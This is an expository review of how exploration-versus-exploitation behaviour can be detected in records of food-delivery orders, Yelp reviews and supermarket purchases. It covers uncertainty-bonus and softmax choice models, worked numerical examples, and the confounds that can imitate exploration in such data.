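# Evidence of exploration in records of what people buy, eat, read and listen to

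## What exploration is and how it could show in choice records

In the study of decision-making, exploration means choosing an option one knows little about when a better-known one is available. Exploitation means choosing the option that past experience suggests is best. For example, a diner might choose between her usual restaurant, which is reliably good, and one that opened last month, which could be better or worse. Trying the new one risks a poor meal, but she learns something she can use in later choices. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, call this the "restaurant problem" and note that no single method solves it in every environment.

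Psychologists have mostly studied exploration with computerised slot machines, whose payouts participants learn by playing. Outside the laboratory, the same behaviour should also appear in companies' records of food orders, supermarket baskets, book purchases and music streams. This matters to anyone who infers tastes from choices, because people sometimes choose something to find out whether they like it, and a recommender system that treats that choice as a settled preference will misjudge their tastes. But people also try new things because they are bored, there is a discount, or the usual place is shut. Distinguishing exploration from these other reasons requires a fairly precise idea of what exploration should look like.

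### What an untried restaurant is worth

Suppose the diner holds two numbers about each restaurant. The first is its estimated mean, m: how good she expects a meal there to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is her uncertainty, s, which is the standard deviation of her belief about the place's true average quality. If s is large, the truth could lie far from m in either direction. A diner who only exploits compares the m's. One who explores might instead value each restaurant at

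m + b × s

where b is the weight she gives to uncertainty. The term b × s is the uncertainty bonus. Computer scientists know rules of this shape as upper confidence bound rules, since they credit an option with roughly the best it could plausibly turn out to be.

In a made-up example, the usual restaurant has m = 0.70 and s = 0.10, and the new one has m = 0.60 and s = 0.30. With b = 0, she chooses the usual restaurant. With b = 1, the usual restaurant has a value of 0.80 and the new one 0.90, so she goes to the new one even though she expects a slightly worse meal there. She prefers the new one whenever b is above 0.5.

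Real choices are less tidy, so researchers usually pass the values through a softmax rule, which gives higher-valued options higher probabilities. For two restaurants, with V standing for m + b × s,

P(new) = exp(V(new)/T) / [exp(V(new)/T) + exp(V(usual)/T)]

T is the temperature. When T is near zero, the diner almost always picks the restaurant with the higher value, and as T grows her choice approaches a coin toss. At T = 0.1, the diner with b = 0 tries the new restaurant with probability 0.27 and the diner with b = 1 with probability 0.73. Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, fitted a rule of this form to laboratory choices. Adding the bonus improved the fit under all three learning models they tried.

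### How uncertainty shrinks

Each meal moves both numbers. Let R be the quality of tonight's meal and v the standard deviation of meals around the restaurant's average (even a good kitchen has off nights). The standard Bayesian update, which Guo and Yu set out, starts from a learning rate

g = s² / (s² + v²)

and then replaces m with m + g × (R − m) and s² with (1 − g) × s². Restaurants she did not visit keep their old values.

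If her initial uncertainty and v are both 0.30, then g is one half on the first visit, s² halves, and s falls to about 0.21. After n visits s equals 0.30/√(1 + n), which is 0.15 after three visits and 0.10 after eight. The first meal removes nearly a third of the initial uncertainty, and the ninth removes hardly any.

Exploration under this rule therefore ends on its own. Suppose the diner with b = 1 always chooses the restaurant with the higher value. She visits the new restaurant and gets the 0.60 meal she expected. Its value is now 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81, just above the usual place's 0.80, so she goes again. A second such meal lowers the value to 0.77, and she returns to her usual place. If the first meal had been poor, say 0.30, m would have dropped to 0.45 and the value to 0.66, and she would have switched back immediately. A first meal of 0.90 would have raised the value to 0.96. Guo and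 Yu plot a similar sequence from a real participant, who tried a novel option, got 24 points out of a possible 100, and switched to the option that looked best, although the novel one was still the most uncertain of the three.

All this assumes that the diner thinks restaurants stay the same, but she may expect them to change. Guo and Yu reanalysed data from 21 people who each played 128 games with fixed average payouts. The experimenters had told the players that the options would not change within a game, but the best-fitting model was one in which people expect the averages to drift. Under such a model, uncertainty about an option can grow again when people stop choosing it, so returning to a restaurant after two years away may itself be exploration.

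### Directed exploration, random exploration and decision noise

Choices that follow the bonus are directed exploration, meaning that they favour the options whose value the chooser is most uncertain about. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) isolated this behaviour in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*. Their 31 participants chose between two options, each labelled "safe" (the same payout every time) or "risky" (payouts varying around a fixed average). When one option was safe and the other risky, participants tended to choose the risky one even when the expected values were equal. A softmax rule without a bonus cannot produce this preference, because it splits choices evenly between options of equal value.

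Random exploration is variability in choice that helps the chooser learn without aiming at particular uncertain options. In Thompson sampling, the best-known version, the diner draws one plausible quality for each restaurant at random from her belief and goes to the restaurant with the highest draw. If two restaurants differ by 0.10 in estimated mean and she knows both well (s = 0.10), she picks the one with the lower estimate about 24% of the time. If both are unfamiliar (s = 0.30), she picks it about 41% of the time. This share never exceeds one half, whereas a large enough bonus for uncertainty can make her choose an uncertain restaurant with a lower estimate well over half the time.

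In the same experiment, Tomov and colleagues compared pairs of risky options with pairs of safe ones. Choices tracked the difference in value less closely when both options were risky, but the evidence for this was weak in their small sample (p = 0.07). Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, ran the task with 116 people and found a clear effect. They use "random exploration" only for randomness that rises with total uncertainty, and they treat a person's overall level of randomness, which a softmax temperature measures, as separate.

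Exploration differs from decision noise, which is variability that comes from error and serves no purpose. A diner who taps the wrong restaurant on her phone is not exploring, even though she learns something about the restaurant.

Two findings limit what the simple bonus can explain. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 participants chose which of two card tables to learn about. They generally picked the one they knew less about, but on roughly a fifth of trials, those where overall uncertainty was highest, they preferred the better-known one. Someone new to a city might likewise stick to a chain she half knows. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* reports that a novelty-seeking model predicted most participants better than an information-seeking one. Novelty and s both fall as a person gains experience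 of an option, so it will be hard to tell from a count of past orders whether someone wants to learn or just likes new things.

### Why a high temperature is ambiguous

If the softmax rule is fitted to a year of someone's food orders, a high T shows only that the fitted values predict the choices poorly. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of a diner who avoids a restaurant whenever a former partner is going in. The diner's behaviour is regular, but an analyst who does not know about the former partner will attribute it to randomness. A wrong assumption about beliefs has a similar effect. The drifting-belief model that Guo and Yu favour classed more than half of participants' first free choices as driven by uncertainty, while a model with fixed beliefs attributed more of them to noise.

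The softmax rule also has a purely mathematical ambiguity, because it depends only on the ratio of the value difference to T. A diner who cares half as much about the difference makes the same choices as one whose temperature has doubled. Wang and Wilson derive the equivalent result for their own model, in which more noise and a weaker response to reward are interchangeable. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of learning across development, warns that the temperature parameter can reflect exploration or decision noise. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis*, also a review, adds that a high temperature may simply mean the researcher is using the wrong model.

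Laboratory experiments can reveal more about exploration by varying how useful new information is. In the Horizon Task, participants play four instructed rounds on two slot machines and then make either one free choice or six. What they learn from the first free choice can help them only if they have more choices to make. Similarly, trying somewhere new is more useful to a visitor who is staying in town for a while than to one who leaves tomorrow. Among the 65 people whom Wang and Wilson analysed, those first free choices more often went to the machine seen less when the game was longer. In longer games, people also more often picked the machine with the lower average so far, even when they had seen both equally. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports the same two shifts, and *Humans use directed and random exploration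 to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014) concluded that people can control both information seeking and the variability of their choices to explore.

The extra variability could still have a hidden cause, so Wang and Wilson gave participants each game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. If a person picks the worse-looking machine purely by chance, with probability p, their two choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% when p is 0.2. If the choice depends entirely on some unmeasured but consistent reaction to the screen, the two never differ. The actual rate was in between. Wang and Wilson estimated that at least 14% of the variability (95% interval 5% to 29%) was a consistent response to what participants saw, which leaves up to 86% as random. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied 1,392 participants over about 1.27 million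 trials. They trained neural networks to find any pattern the usual model misses. The networks fitted behaviour better overall, but choices in long games were still less predictable than choices in short ones.

So a good part of the variability is probably random, and it increases when exploring is more useful. This does not quite prove that the randomness is purposeful. Wang and Wilson point out that the best choice is harder to work out in a long game, so mistakes could also increase with the horizon. A log of food orders never repeats the same evening and rarely contains an isolated change in horizon, so fitting a temperature to it cannot rule out any of these explanations.

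### Five signatures and what could imitate them

The choice rules still give three predictions that an analyst can look for. The most direct is that people favour the lesser-known of two options with equal expected value, because the bonus is then the only difference between them. Another is that exploration falls with experience, since s shrinks. The last is that b should be zero on the last evening in town, when information has no further use, and larger when many choices lie ahead.

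The fourth prediction is that people return after good outcomes and leave after bad ones, as the diner did above. This is weak evidence on its own, because someone who never explored on purpose would also learn from a bad meal. The fifth is that people's new choices should resemble their past successes, because people generalise, estimating the value of an untried option from experience with similar ones. Someone who has liked three ramen bars, for example, starts with a high m for a fourth. In *Exploration in the wild*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues looked for this and other signs of exploration in food-delivery orders.

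Each signature has at least one rival that could leave the same pattern in a record.

| Signature | Rival | How the rival produces the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People favour the lesser-known option at equal expected value | Promotion | New items often come with a discount or a place at the top of the page |
| Exploration falls with experience | Heterogeneity (lasting differences between people) | Adventurous customers leave the service early, so the average falls while no individual changes |
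| Exploration rises when more choices lie ahead | A changing menu | People with a long stay ahead have often just arrived, and almost everything on offer is new to them |
| People return after good outcomes and leave after bad ones | Satiation; popularity | A bored customer enjoys the meal less and then goes elsewhere; widely liked places collect both high ratings and repeat orders |
| New tries resemble past successes | Heterogeneity; popularity | A fixed taste for noodles produces one noodle order after another with no learning; a fashion for them does the same across a whole city |

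Satiation, a temporary fall in enjoyment after repeated consumption, is probably the most familiar of these. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models it as a level that rises each time a person consumes an item and falls when they don't, so enjoyment drops and later recovers. Liking can also rise over the first few exposures and peak before boredom sets in, an inverted U described in psychological research that *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) reviews. A bored diner and an exploring one both leave their usual restaurant, but they should differ in where they go, because boredom alone gives no reason to prefer an unknown place to a familiar second favourite. Returns after a long absence are less useful for telling the two apart, because either recovered appetite or renewed uncertainty could explain them.

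Heterogeneity among customers can be mistaken for a change in behavior or an effect of past choices, and the error can be large. Suppose half of a service's customers try a new restaurant on five orders in ten and quit after their tenth order, while the other half do so on one order in ten and stay. The average rate of new tries falls from 30% over the first ten orders to 10% afterward, though nobody has changed. In *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026) studied 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 American households. In 59% of cases, a household bought the same category as the time before. A model without lasting household tastes estimates strong state dependence, an effect of a past choice itself on the probability of making it again, with coefficients of about 1.5 to 2.5, depending on the category. Allowing for such tastes lowers the range to 0.02 to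 0.29. For cola, a previous purchase then multiplies the odds of another by about 1.15, compared with 4.6 in the model without lasting tastes.

Their method compares different orderings of a household's purchases. Reordering the purchases doesn't change the total contribution of the household's lasting tastes, so the comparison can cancel those tastes out and leave the effects of past choices and prices. The price coefficient barely changed, staying near −0.11, but most of the apparent effect of past choices had come from stable differences between households. An apparent decline in exploration could also come from such differences.

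Chance alone can also produce the second signature. If a person picks at random from a fixed list of 20 restaurants, her first order is always from a new place. The probability of ordering from a new place falls to 0.60 on the eleventh order and 0.21 on the thirty-first, because fewer untried places remain. To attribute a fall to learning, an analyst has to show that it is steeper than this.

### Choice sets, outcomes and beliefs

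Much of the difficulty comes from three things that an experimenter controls and a company's log usually omits. One is the choice set, the options a person was choosing among. In a laboratory task with two slot machines, both are on the screen. A food-order log records the order but often not which restaurants were open, which ones the app displayed, or how far the customer scrolled. Similarly, a switch to an unfamiliar brand may mean only that the usual one was out of stock. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the choice set entirely determines what people choose and their choices carry no information about preferences.

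The resulting error can be large. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates the share each of five brands would have if every shopper considered all of them. In one market, a brand labelled O has an estimated share of 17%, the fourth largest, when choice sets are treated as known. Allowing for unseen choice sets raises the estimate to 50%, the largest of the five. Since the uncertainty bonus is whatever remains after accounting for expected value, an error that large in an option's value could hide a real bonus or produce a false one.

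Choice records also often lack outcomes. In a slot machine experiment, the participant and the experimenter both see the points immediately, and the update for m is calculated from them. A record of someone ordering a curry doesn't show whether she enjoyed it unless she leaves a rating, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

Beliefs are harder still. People more often choose the options they like and so come to know them better, so high m and low s go together in ordinary data. Guo and Yu describe this as a basic obstacle even in experiments, where the remedy is to dictate the early choices. In half of the games they analysed, participants had seen one option four times, another twice and the third not at all before they could choose freely. Another problem is that some people simply like ambiguity and others avoid it. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed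 exploration in humans* explains that games with a single free choice give a baseline for each person, and that exploration is the change from this baseline when more choices follow.

No one controls what a customer knows about a restaurant before her first recorded order. That order may be her tenth meal there, if she used to walk in. She may also have read reviews or asked a friend, and Morishita and Suzuki describe how people use other diners' experience this way to avoid paying for a bad meal. In either case, her s is smaller than a count of her orders would imply, and an order that looks like a venture into something unfamiliar may be a fairly safe choice.

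## Food-delivery orders and restaurant visits

In *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice* (2019), Schulz, Bhui, Love, Brier, Todd and Gershman looked for exploration in 1,613,967 orders that 195,333 customers placed through Deliveroo, an online food-delivery service. Otto, Devine and colleagues later reused the data in *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* (2022), which reports that the orders date from February and March 2018 and cover 30,552 restaurants, 180 cuisine types and 197 cities.

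Schulz and colleagues counted a restaurant as new to a customer if she had no earlier order from it in the data. By that definition, customers rated orders from new restaurants lower than repeat orders, so exploring seemed to lead to less satisfying meals. Customers explored more in cities with better restaurants. They also favoured restaurants whose quality was more uncertain, and seemed to generalise from the features of restaurants when deciding what to try. Schulz and colleagues concluded that people explore in a directed way outside the laboratory too. Each of these findings has other possible explanations, some of which arise from how orders are labelled as new.

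### When an old favourite counts as new

The average customer placed about eight orders in the two months. A customer who chose at random among four regular restaurants for all eight orders, and never tried anywhere else, would still appear to explore. Her first order would always count as new because the data include no earlier orders from her. The probability that an order counts as new would then fall steeply, to 13% by her eighth. On average, 3.6 of her eight orders (45%) would count as exploration.

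It helps to use the start of the log only to learn where the customer has already been. If the analyst treats this customer's first four orders as history in this way, the share of false first tries among the other four is 22%. In *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, Aziz, Li and Telang set aside four weeks as history from about 16 weeks of orders on a delivery platform in a large Asian city. In the data as a whole, customers who ordered in a given week tried an average of 0.92 "new" restaurants that week, and Aziz and colleagues attribute this high figure to the purchases they could not see.

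The mislabelling probably makes the preference for uncertain restaurants look weaker than it is. Old favourites tend to be popular places with many ratings, so mixing them in with true first visits should hide a taste for lesser-known places. But the mislabelling could exaggerate the difference between cities, because customers in a city with more good restaurants may have more regular haunts. If the customer above had eight regular restaurants instead of four, 66% of her orders would count as exploration, even though she still wouldn't have tried anything new.

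### Lower ratings and better cities

First orders could get lower ratings than repeat orders because customers give up a reliable meal to learn about a new restaurant, or simply because people go back to restaurants they liked. Suppose a customer tries three restaurants, rates them 3, 4 and 5 stars, and then reorders equally often from the last two. Her first orders average 4.0 stars and her repeat orders 4.5. If all three restaurants looked equally good to her beforehand, she gave up nothing by trying any of them.

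A customer who explores gives up the difference in estimated means (the m's) at the moment of choice. A rating comes after the meal, so it also reflects luck and selection. Favourites mislabelled as first orders shrink the gap in ratings. If 45% of her apparent first orders were really repeats, the half-star gap would show up as 0.28 stars. The lower ratings therefore suggest that first orders turn out worse on average, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much customers knowingly gave up.

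The finding about cities fits the common-sense idea that an untried restaurant is a safer bet where most restaurants are good. The choice rule implies the finding only if a customer's usual place improves less than the untried one, because equal improvements leave the difference between their values unchanged. With a five-star ceiling, the usual place may well improve less. For example, if the average restaurant has 3.8 stars and a customer's favourite has 4.8, trying an average restaurant means giving up a full star. In a city where the figures are 4.4 and 4.9, it means giving up half a star.

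An experiment supports the idea that people judge restaurants against the local standard. Christian et al. (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's Restaurant Problem*, studied how people decide when to stop trying new restaurants and return to the best one so far, if they want the highest total score across all the nights. When the distribution of quality changed, people's thresholds for going back shifted up or down but kept the same slope. If every restaurant in town were one star better, diners like these would not explore more.

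Cities differ in other ways too. A city with better-rated restaurants may also have more of them, which would make a customer more likely to order from a new one, whatever her reasons. A comparison across 197 cities cannot remove these differences, but comparing the same customer before and after a change in the restaurants available to her would remove many of them.

### Generalising from similar restaurants

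A customer can generalise from past meals to an untried restaurant by averaging how much she enjoyed them, with more weight on meals from similar restaurants. Suppose her enjoyment averages 0.8 at ramen bars and 0.4 at burger places. For an untried ramen bar, if she gives the ramen meals a weight of 0.9 and the burger meals 0.1, her estimate is 0.76. For an untried burger place, with the weights reversed, it is 0.44. Past meals at similar restaurants also reduce her uncertainty, so she can be surer about another ramen bar than about her first Ethiopian restaurant.

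Restaurant features that help predict which new places a customer tries are therefore evidence for generalisation, but a lasting taste for noodles would make them predictive as well. The app can add to the resemblance. Deliveroo's *Ranking and referencing our partners* lists the user's own ratings among the things that affect the order in which she sees restaurants. If she rates a chain highly and the app then moves its other branches up her list, her next new order will look like a past success without much inference on her part. (The page describes recent practice, and the ranking may have worked differently in 2018.)

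How people respond to the outcome of an order or visit is a better test. After a bad meal at a new ramen bar, someone who generalises should become less likely to try another ramen bar but no less likely to try a curry house. Someone with a fixed taste for noodles would still try another ramen bar.

### Few ratings as a measure of uncertainty

A log of orders doesn't record the uncertainty s, so analysts usually use other people's ratings instead. They treat a restaurant as more uncertain if it has few ratings or if its ratings vary widely. *Individual curiosity modulates exploration in sequential book selection* uses both measures for books.

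The statistical reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the average of n ratings has a standard error of 1/√n stars. Deliveroo currently shows a restaurant's rating only after 10 rated orders, when the standard error is 0.32 stars. The rating shown is the average of the last 400 ratings, so its standard error never falls below 0.05 stars.

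What a diner wants to know, however, is how much she herself will like the food. Suppose lasting differences in taste account for 0.6 stars of the spread between people. Her uncertainty after seeing n ratings from strangers is then

√(0.6² + 1²/n)

or 0.68 stars with 10 ratings and 0.60 with 400. Forty times as many ratings reduce her uncertainty by only about a ninth, because strangers cannot tell her what she likes. Her own meals can, and so can her experience of similar restaurants. The number of ratings on the screen is the same for someone who has walked past the place every day for years and someone who moved to the city last week.

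Restaurants with few ratings also tend to have other attractions. The most obvious is being new. Deliveroo's *Other Policies* describes a carousel of newly registered restaurants, which puts places with few ratings in front of customers. Deliveroo also includes promotions among its ranking criteria, and a restaurant that needs customers has good reason to offer a discount. A small kitchen that serves only the surrounding streets will also collect few ratings, and its customers, who all live nearby, will get their food quickly.

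Ranking by rating has the opposite effect, at least for places with enough ratings to show. Deliveroo moves restaurants with good ratings up the list. More orders then bring more ratings, so established favourites end up with both a high position and many ratings. The ranking by itself would therefore tend to hide a preference for restaurants with few ratings. An analyst who still finds such a preference cannot tell how much of it would remain after accounting for carousels, discounts and short delivery times unless she has a record of what each customer saw.

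Some platforms do the exploring themselves. *Food Discovery with Uber Eats* (2019) describes how the delivery service computes an upper confidence bound score for each restaurant from how often the app has displayed it, how many clicks it got and a boosting factor. A new restaurant starts with a high score, so it ranks highly. As customers see it more often, the score falls, and its rank comes to depend on relevance and other goals. One purpose is to keep the app from showing nearly everyone the same few popular places. Uber also says that looking after the marketplace as a whole has the side benefit of giving customers a more diverse selection.

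Suppose customers on such an app simply order from whatever is near the top. Their orders will favour restaurants with little history, and less so as the history builds up. A model fitted to those orders would estimate a positive uncertainty bonus, but the bonus would come from the ranking program, not the customers. Whether or not Deliveroo's ranking worked this way in early 2018, the possibility makes a bonus estimated from orders ambiguous when the analyst cannot see what customers were shown.

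Comparing customers who look at the same restaurant on the same evening would remove much of the problem. The opening date, discount and number of ratings are then the same for everyone, but customers differ in their experience of similar restaurants. If those who know least about that type of food are more likely to try it than their expected enjoyment alone would explain, the case for directed exploration is much stronger.

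### What happened when ratings became less informative

An experiment can also change how much customers learn from ratings. The platform that Aziz and colleagues studied had found that its ratings bunched together. In one neighbourhood, 35 of the 48 restaurants displayed 4.1, 4.2 or 4.3 stars, so the company spread the ratings out and lowered their average across the city. More than a year later, in April 2017, the researchers had the company restore the old ratings in one fairly isolated neighbourhood, while the rest of the city kept the new ones.

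In the treated neighbourhood, the average displayed rating rose from 3.45 to 4.16 stars, although the restaurants themselves hadn't changed. The variance in ratings between restaurants fell by 55%, and the number of distinct ratings on display fell from 12 to 8, so the ratings were less useful for telling good restaurants from mediocre ones.

Aziz and colleagues then compared changes in these customers' behaviour with changes elsewhere in the city. Over the next four weeks, orders rose by about 3.5%, though the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.1), while the number of restaurants that customers tried for the first time fell by about 7%. Some old favourites were still counted as new, but this inflated the figures in both groups, which had followed similar trends beforehand. A second method, which compared treated customers with a weighted blend of similar untreated ones, put the fall in first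 tries at 25%, with an interval from 6% to 40%. It therefore seems more certain that first tries fell than by how much.

This is hard to explain with a simple uncertainty bonus. Untried restaurants now looked better, and customers had less reliable information about them. With a positive b, both changes should have encouraged people to try more of them. Aziz and colleagues argue that less reliable ratings increase both the risk of a first try and the value of what the customer learns from it, and they conclude that the risk outweighed the value.

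Customers could also have explored less because fewer untried restaurants stood out. The standard deviation of displayed ratings fell from 0.24 to 0.16 stars, so a restaurant two standard deviations above the average was about half a star above it before the change and a third of a star after. People would then have less reason to leave a restaurant they already knew, even if they liked uncertainty. The experiment changed the mean and the spread together and took place in a single neighbourhood, so it cannot separate these explanations. It does show that making restaurants harder to judge can reduce exploration, which would be unexpected if people preferred uncertain options.

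### Restaurant choices on Yelp

Reviews on Yelp, a website and app where people rate local businesses, provide more evidence on how the number of ratings matters. Otto and colleagues treated each restaurant review as evidence that its writer had chosen that restaurant over others. They kept only users with at least 100 reviews, and only their reviews of restaurants in the metropolitan area they reviewed most, assuming they knew the restaurants there best. This left 4,591 users and 53,118 choices in eight areas of the United States and Canada. About four fifths of the users were in Phoenix, Las Vegas or Toronto.

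The reviews do not show what else a person considered, so Otto and colleagues had to construct the choice sets. They used a clustering algorithm that took each restaurant's coordinates once per review and grouped the places where reviews were densest, so neighbourhoods followed people's dining patterns and could take any shape. They then gave each restaurant a single category. If Yelp listed a place under several, such as Italian and pizza, they chose the category term that appeared most often in its reviews. A choice set was every restaurant of one category in one neighbourhood, such as the pizzerias in one part of Pittsburgh, provided there were at least three. Each option's value was its average rating on the date of the review, rounded to the nearest half star as Yelp displays it.

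The sets at least partly reflect the options users were choosing between, because users chose the top-rated restaurant more often when it was further ahead of the runner-up. A one-star lead multiplied the odds by about 1.7. But users chose the top-rated restaurant less often when the set's average rating was higher. Each additional star in the average lowered the odds by about 8%, after allowing for the number of options and the top-rated restaurant's price and number of reviews. The effect remained when the researchers also allowed for the gap between the top two.

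The number of reviews had a larger effect, but users favoured the better-known option, whereas an uncertainty bonus would favour the less-known one. Doubling the top-rated restaurant's reviews multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.3. This is not clear evidence against exploration, because a large, central or long-established restaurant will attract both more reviews and more visits. Restaurants with few ratings may also be running promotions, so neither this result nor the one from Deliveroo isolates how customers felt about uncertainty.

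A laboratory experiment in the same paper suggests another problem with using the number of ratings to measure uncertainty. Sixty-two participants looked at real choice sets from Yelp and, on some trials, estimated how satisfied they would be with a given restaurant on a scale from 0 to 100. At the same star rating, they expected to be more satisfied with restaurants that had more reviews, by about 1.7 points for each doubling. The count therefore affects m as well as s. A four-star restaurant with eight reviews seems both slightly worse and less certain than one with 800, and an analyst who uses the count only as a measure of uncertainty will mix the two effects.

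### Another explanation for choices that look random

Under a softmax rule with fixed values, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two restaurants depends only on those two, so improving a third restaurant reduces both probabilities by the same proportion. Otto and colleagues tested this by looking only at choices of the best or second-best restaurant in a set, which made up 75% of the Yelp choices. Each extra star in the average rating of the remaining restaurants reduced the odds of choosing the best over the second-best by nearly 40%.

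They explain this by context-dependent valuation, in which people judge each restaurant relative to the others on offer. In a simple version, the diner divides each restaurant's value by the average of the set. If two restaurants are rated 4.5 and 4.0 and two others are rated 2.0, the average is 3.125 and the best restaurant's half-star lead becomes 0.16. If the two worst are rated 3.5 instead, the average rises to 3.875 and the lead falls to 0.13. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, the probability of choosing the best restaurant over the second best then falls from 0.83 to 0.78.

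An analyst who uses the raw star ratings will see the same fall and attribute it to a temperature 24% higher in the better neighbourhood. The higher temperature could easily be mistaken for random exploration, although the good alternatives have only made the restaurants seem more alike to the diner. This could also explain why Schulz and colleagues found more exploration in cities with better restaurants, since people who distinguish less sharply between options will spread their orders more widely.

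Differences between people can also break the fixed ratio. Suppose 100 diners care about stars and divide 90 to 10 between the best and second-best pizzerias, while another 100 ignore stars and spread themselves evenly over all four. The best pizzeria gets 115 of the 150 visits to the top two, or 77%. Then the other two pizzerias improve and attract 40 of the diners who care about stars, leaving 54 at the best and 6 at the second-best. The diners who ignore stars still make 25 visits to each. The best pizzeria's share of visits to the top two drops to 72%, although no individual's relative liking for those two has changed.

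Otto and colleagues partly address this problem by letting the effects vary from user to user in their models, and their laboratory experiment addresses more of it. Each participant in the experiment saw many sets of restaurants, with every option on the screen. Participants again chose the top-rated restaurant less often as the set's average rating increased. The effect was much larger than on Yelp, and the odds of choosing that restaurant fell by more than half for each additional star in the average. The participants whose choices shifted most also lowered their expectations of a restaurant most when the restaurants alongside it were good. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers excluded 38 of the 100 participants for failing attention checks, but the same results were significant with those people included. Context-dependent valuation thus has good support as one source of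 apparent randomness.

It is less clear how much context explains in the Deliveroo orders. Otto and colleagues found the effect there too, but it was small, with a coefficient of −0.018, or a reduction in the odds of under 2% per star. They report the same coefficient, and matching results for a control variable, in a separate analysis of Yelp check-ins, so one set of figures is probably a misprint. If the Deliveroo figure is right, context can explain only a little of the variability in those orders.

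Diners' expectations may also affect their ratings. On Yelp, users rated a restaurant slightly higher, relative to its previous average, when its competitors were good. Otto and colleagues suggest that diners rate a meal against what they expected, and that strong competitors had lowered their expectations. *The Bright Side of Lower Quality* similarly finds that people seem to lower their expectations when they go to a worse restaurant than usual, which protects them from disappointment. If Deliveroo customers did the same when they tried somewhere unfamiliar, their ratings would understate how much worse the food was.

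### What reviews, check-ins and orders leave out

Treating a review as a visit works reasonably well for studying which pizzeria someone picked, but badly for telling exploration from exploitation. People normally review a restaurant once, however often they eat there, so a diner who goes to the same place every Friday and a diner who never goes back can leave identical records. A first review may also come after the tenth visit, and it may be dated well after the meal. Users with at least 100 reviews are also unusual. Some probably seek out new restaurants partly to write about them, a reason to explore that most diners don't have.

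Check-ins avoid some of these problems. A Yelp user can check in only when her phone is near the business, so a check-in is better evidence that she was there at that time. Otto and colleagues had 565,661 check-ins. But the app shares each one with the user's friends, and people may be keener to announce a visit to a fashionable restaurant than one to their usual sandwich shop. The dataset also leaves out who made each check-in, so it can show how visits divide between restaurants, but not whether any visit was a customer's first.

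Deliveroo's records link orders to customers, and an order is an actual purchase. Their weakness is in the choice set, the restaurants a customer is assumed to be choosing among. Otto and colleagues grouped restaurants by city and cuisine, such as Mexican food in Coventry, and kept the 821 groups with at least five restaurants. But a customer on one side of a large city may not be able to order from the other side. The platform in the Asian city, for example, showed people only restaurants within five kilometres. If the top-rated Mexican restaurant does not deliver to a customer's address, her order from the second-best looks like a decision to pass up the best, even though she could not have ordered from it.

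On the platform that Aziz and colleagues studied, customers had to rate their last order before they could place another. This gives a much fuller record of outcomes than voluntary reviews, but a customer whose first try was so bad that she gave up on the app never rated that order.

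## Supermarket purchases and the pull of past choices

Supermarket loyalty cards can link a household's coffee purchases over years, a much longer period than the food-delivery data cover, so analysts can see what a shopper does after buying the same product two, five or twenty times in a row. Peter Riefer, Bradley Love and colleagues, from University College London and the customer-data company dunnhumby, used card records from the British supermarket Tesco to follow more than 280,000 people for about five years. The longer people had kept buying one product, the less likely they were to switch the next time.

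Love thinks this happens because people come to prefer whatever they have been choosing. The finding also seems to conflict with the idea of an uncertainty bonus, which suggests that someone who hasn't tried a rival coffee for a year might grow curious about it.

### Runs of the same product

Bainbridge, in *When people are willing to try new products*, gives Love's account of the method. The team studied beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, washing detergent and yogurt, which people buy often and which have obvious competitors. They kept people with at least 50 purchases in a category, which left between 39,105 and 79,988 shoppers per category. They then predicted each purchase from a single number, n, which is how many times in a row the shopper had just repeated the same product. In symbols,

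log odds of switching = a + c × n

where the odds are the probability of switching divided by the probability of repeating. In a made-up case with a = −0.85 and c = −0.2, a shopper who has just changed products switches again 30% of the time, and after five repeats she does so 14% of the time. Most shoppers showed a decline of this kind, but about 10% became more likely to switch as a run went on. People with a strong decline in one category tended to have one in the others too. The overall rate of switching was the same in the first two and a half years as in the last, so people did not settle down for good.

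Switching is only a rough measure of exploration, because a household that alternates between two beers it has known for a decade switches constantly but learns almost nothing.

### Different shoppers or changing shoppers

Lasting differences between shoppers can look like change here as well. Suppose half of all shoppers switch with probability 0.5 at every purchase and the other half with probability 0.1, and everyone starts a run at the same time. Most frequent switchers soon end their runs, so infrequent switchers make up a growing share of the shoppers still on one.

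| Repeats so far | Frequent switchers among those still repeating | Group's switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |
| 5 | 5% | 12% |

The illusion is larger in a long record, because frequent switchers also start more runs. If both groups make the same number of purchases, frequent switchers make five in six of the purchases that immediately follow a switch. The pooled switching rate then falls from 43% immediately after a switch to 18% after five repeat purchases.

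Love's team avoided this problem by fitting the model to each shopper separately. If a shopper's switching probability never changes, the length of her current run doesn't help predict her next purchase. The estimated c would then be negative for about half of shoppers and positive for the other half by chance, but only one in ten showed a rise. Short records bias such estimates slightly, but towards more switching after long runs, the opposite of the pattern in the data. Lasting differences between people therefore can't explain most of the result.

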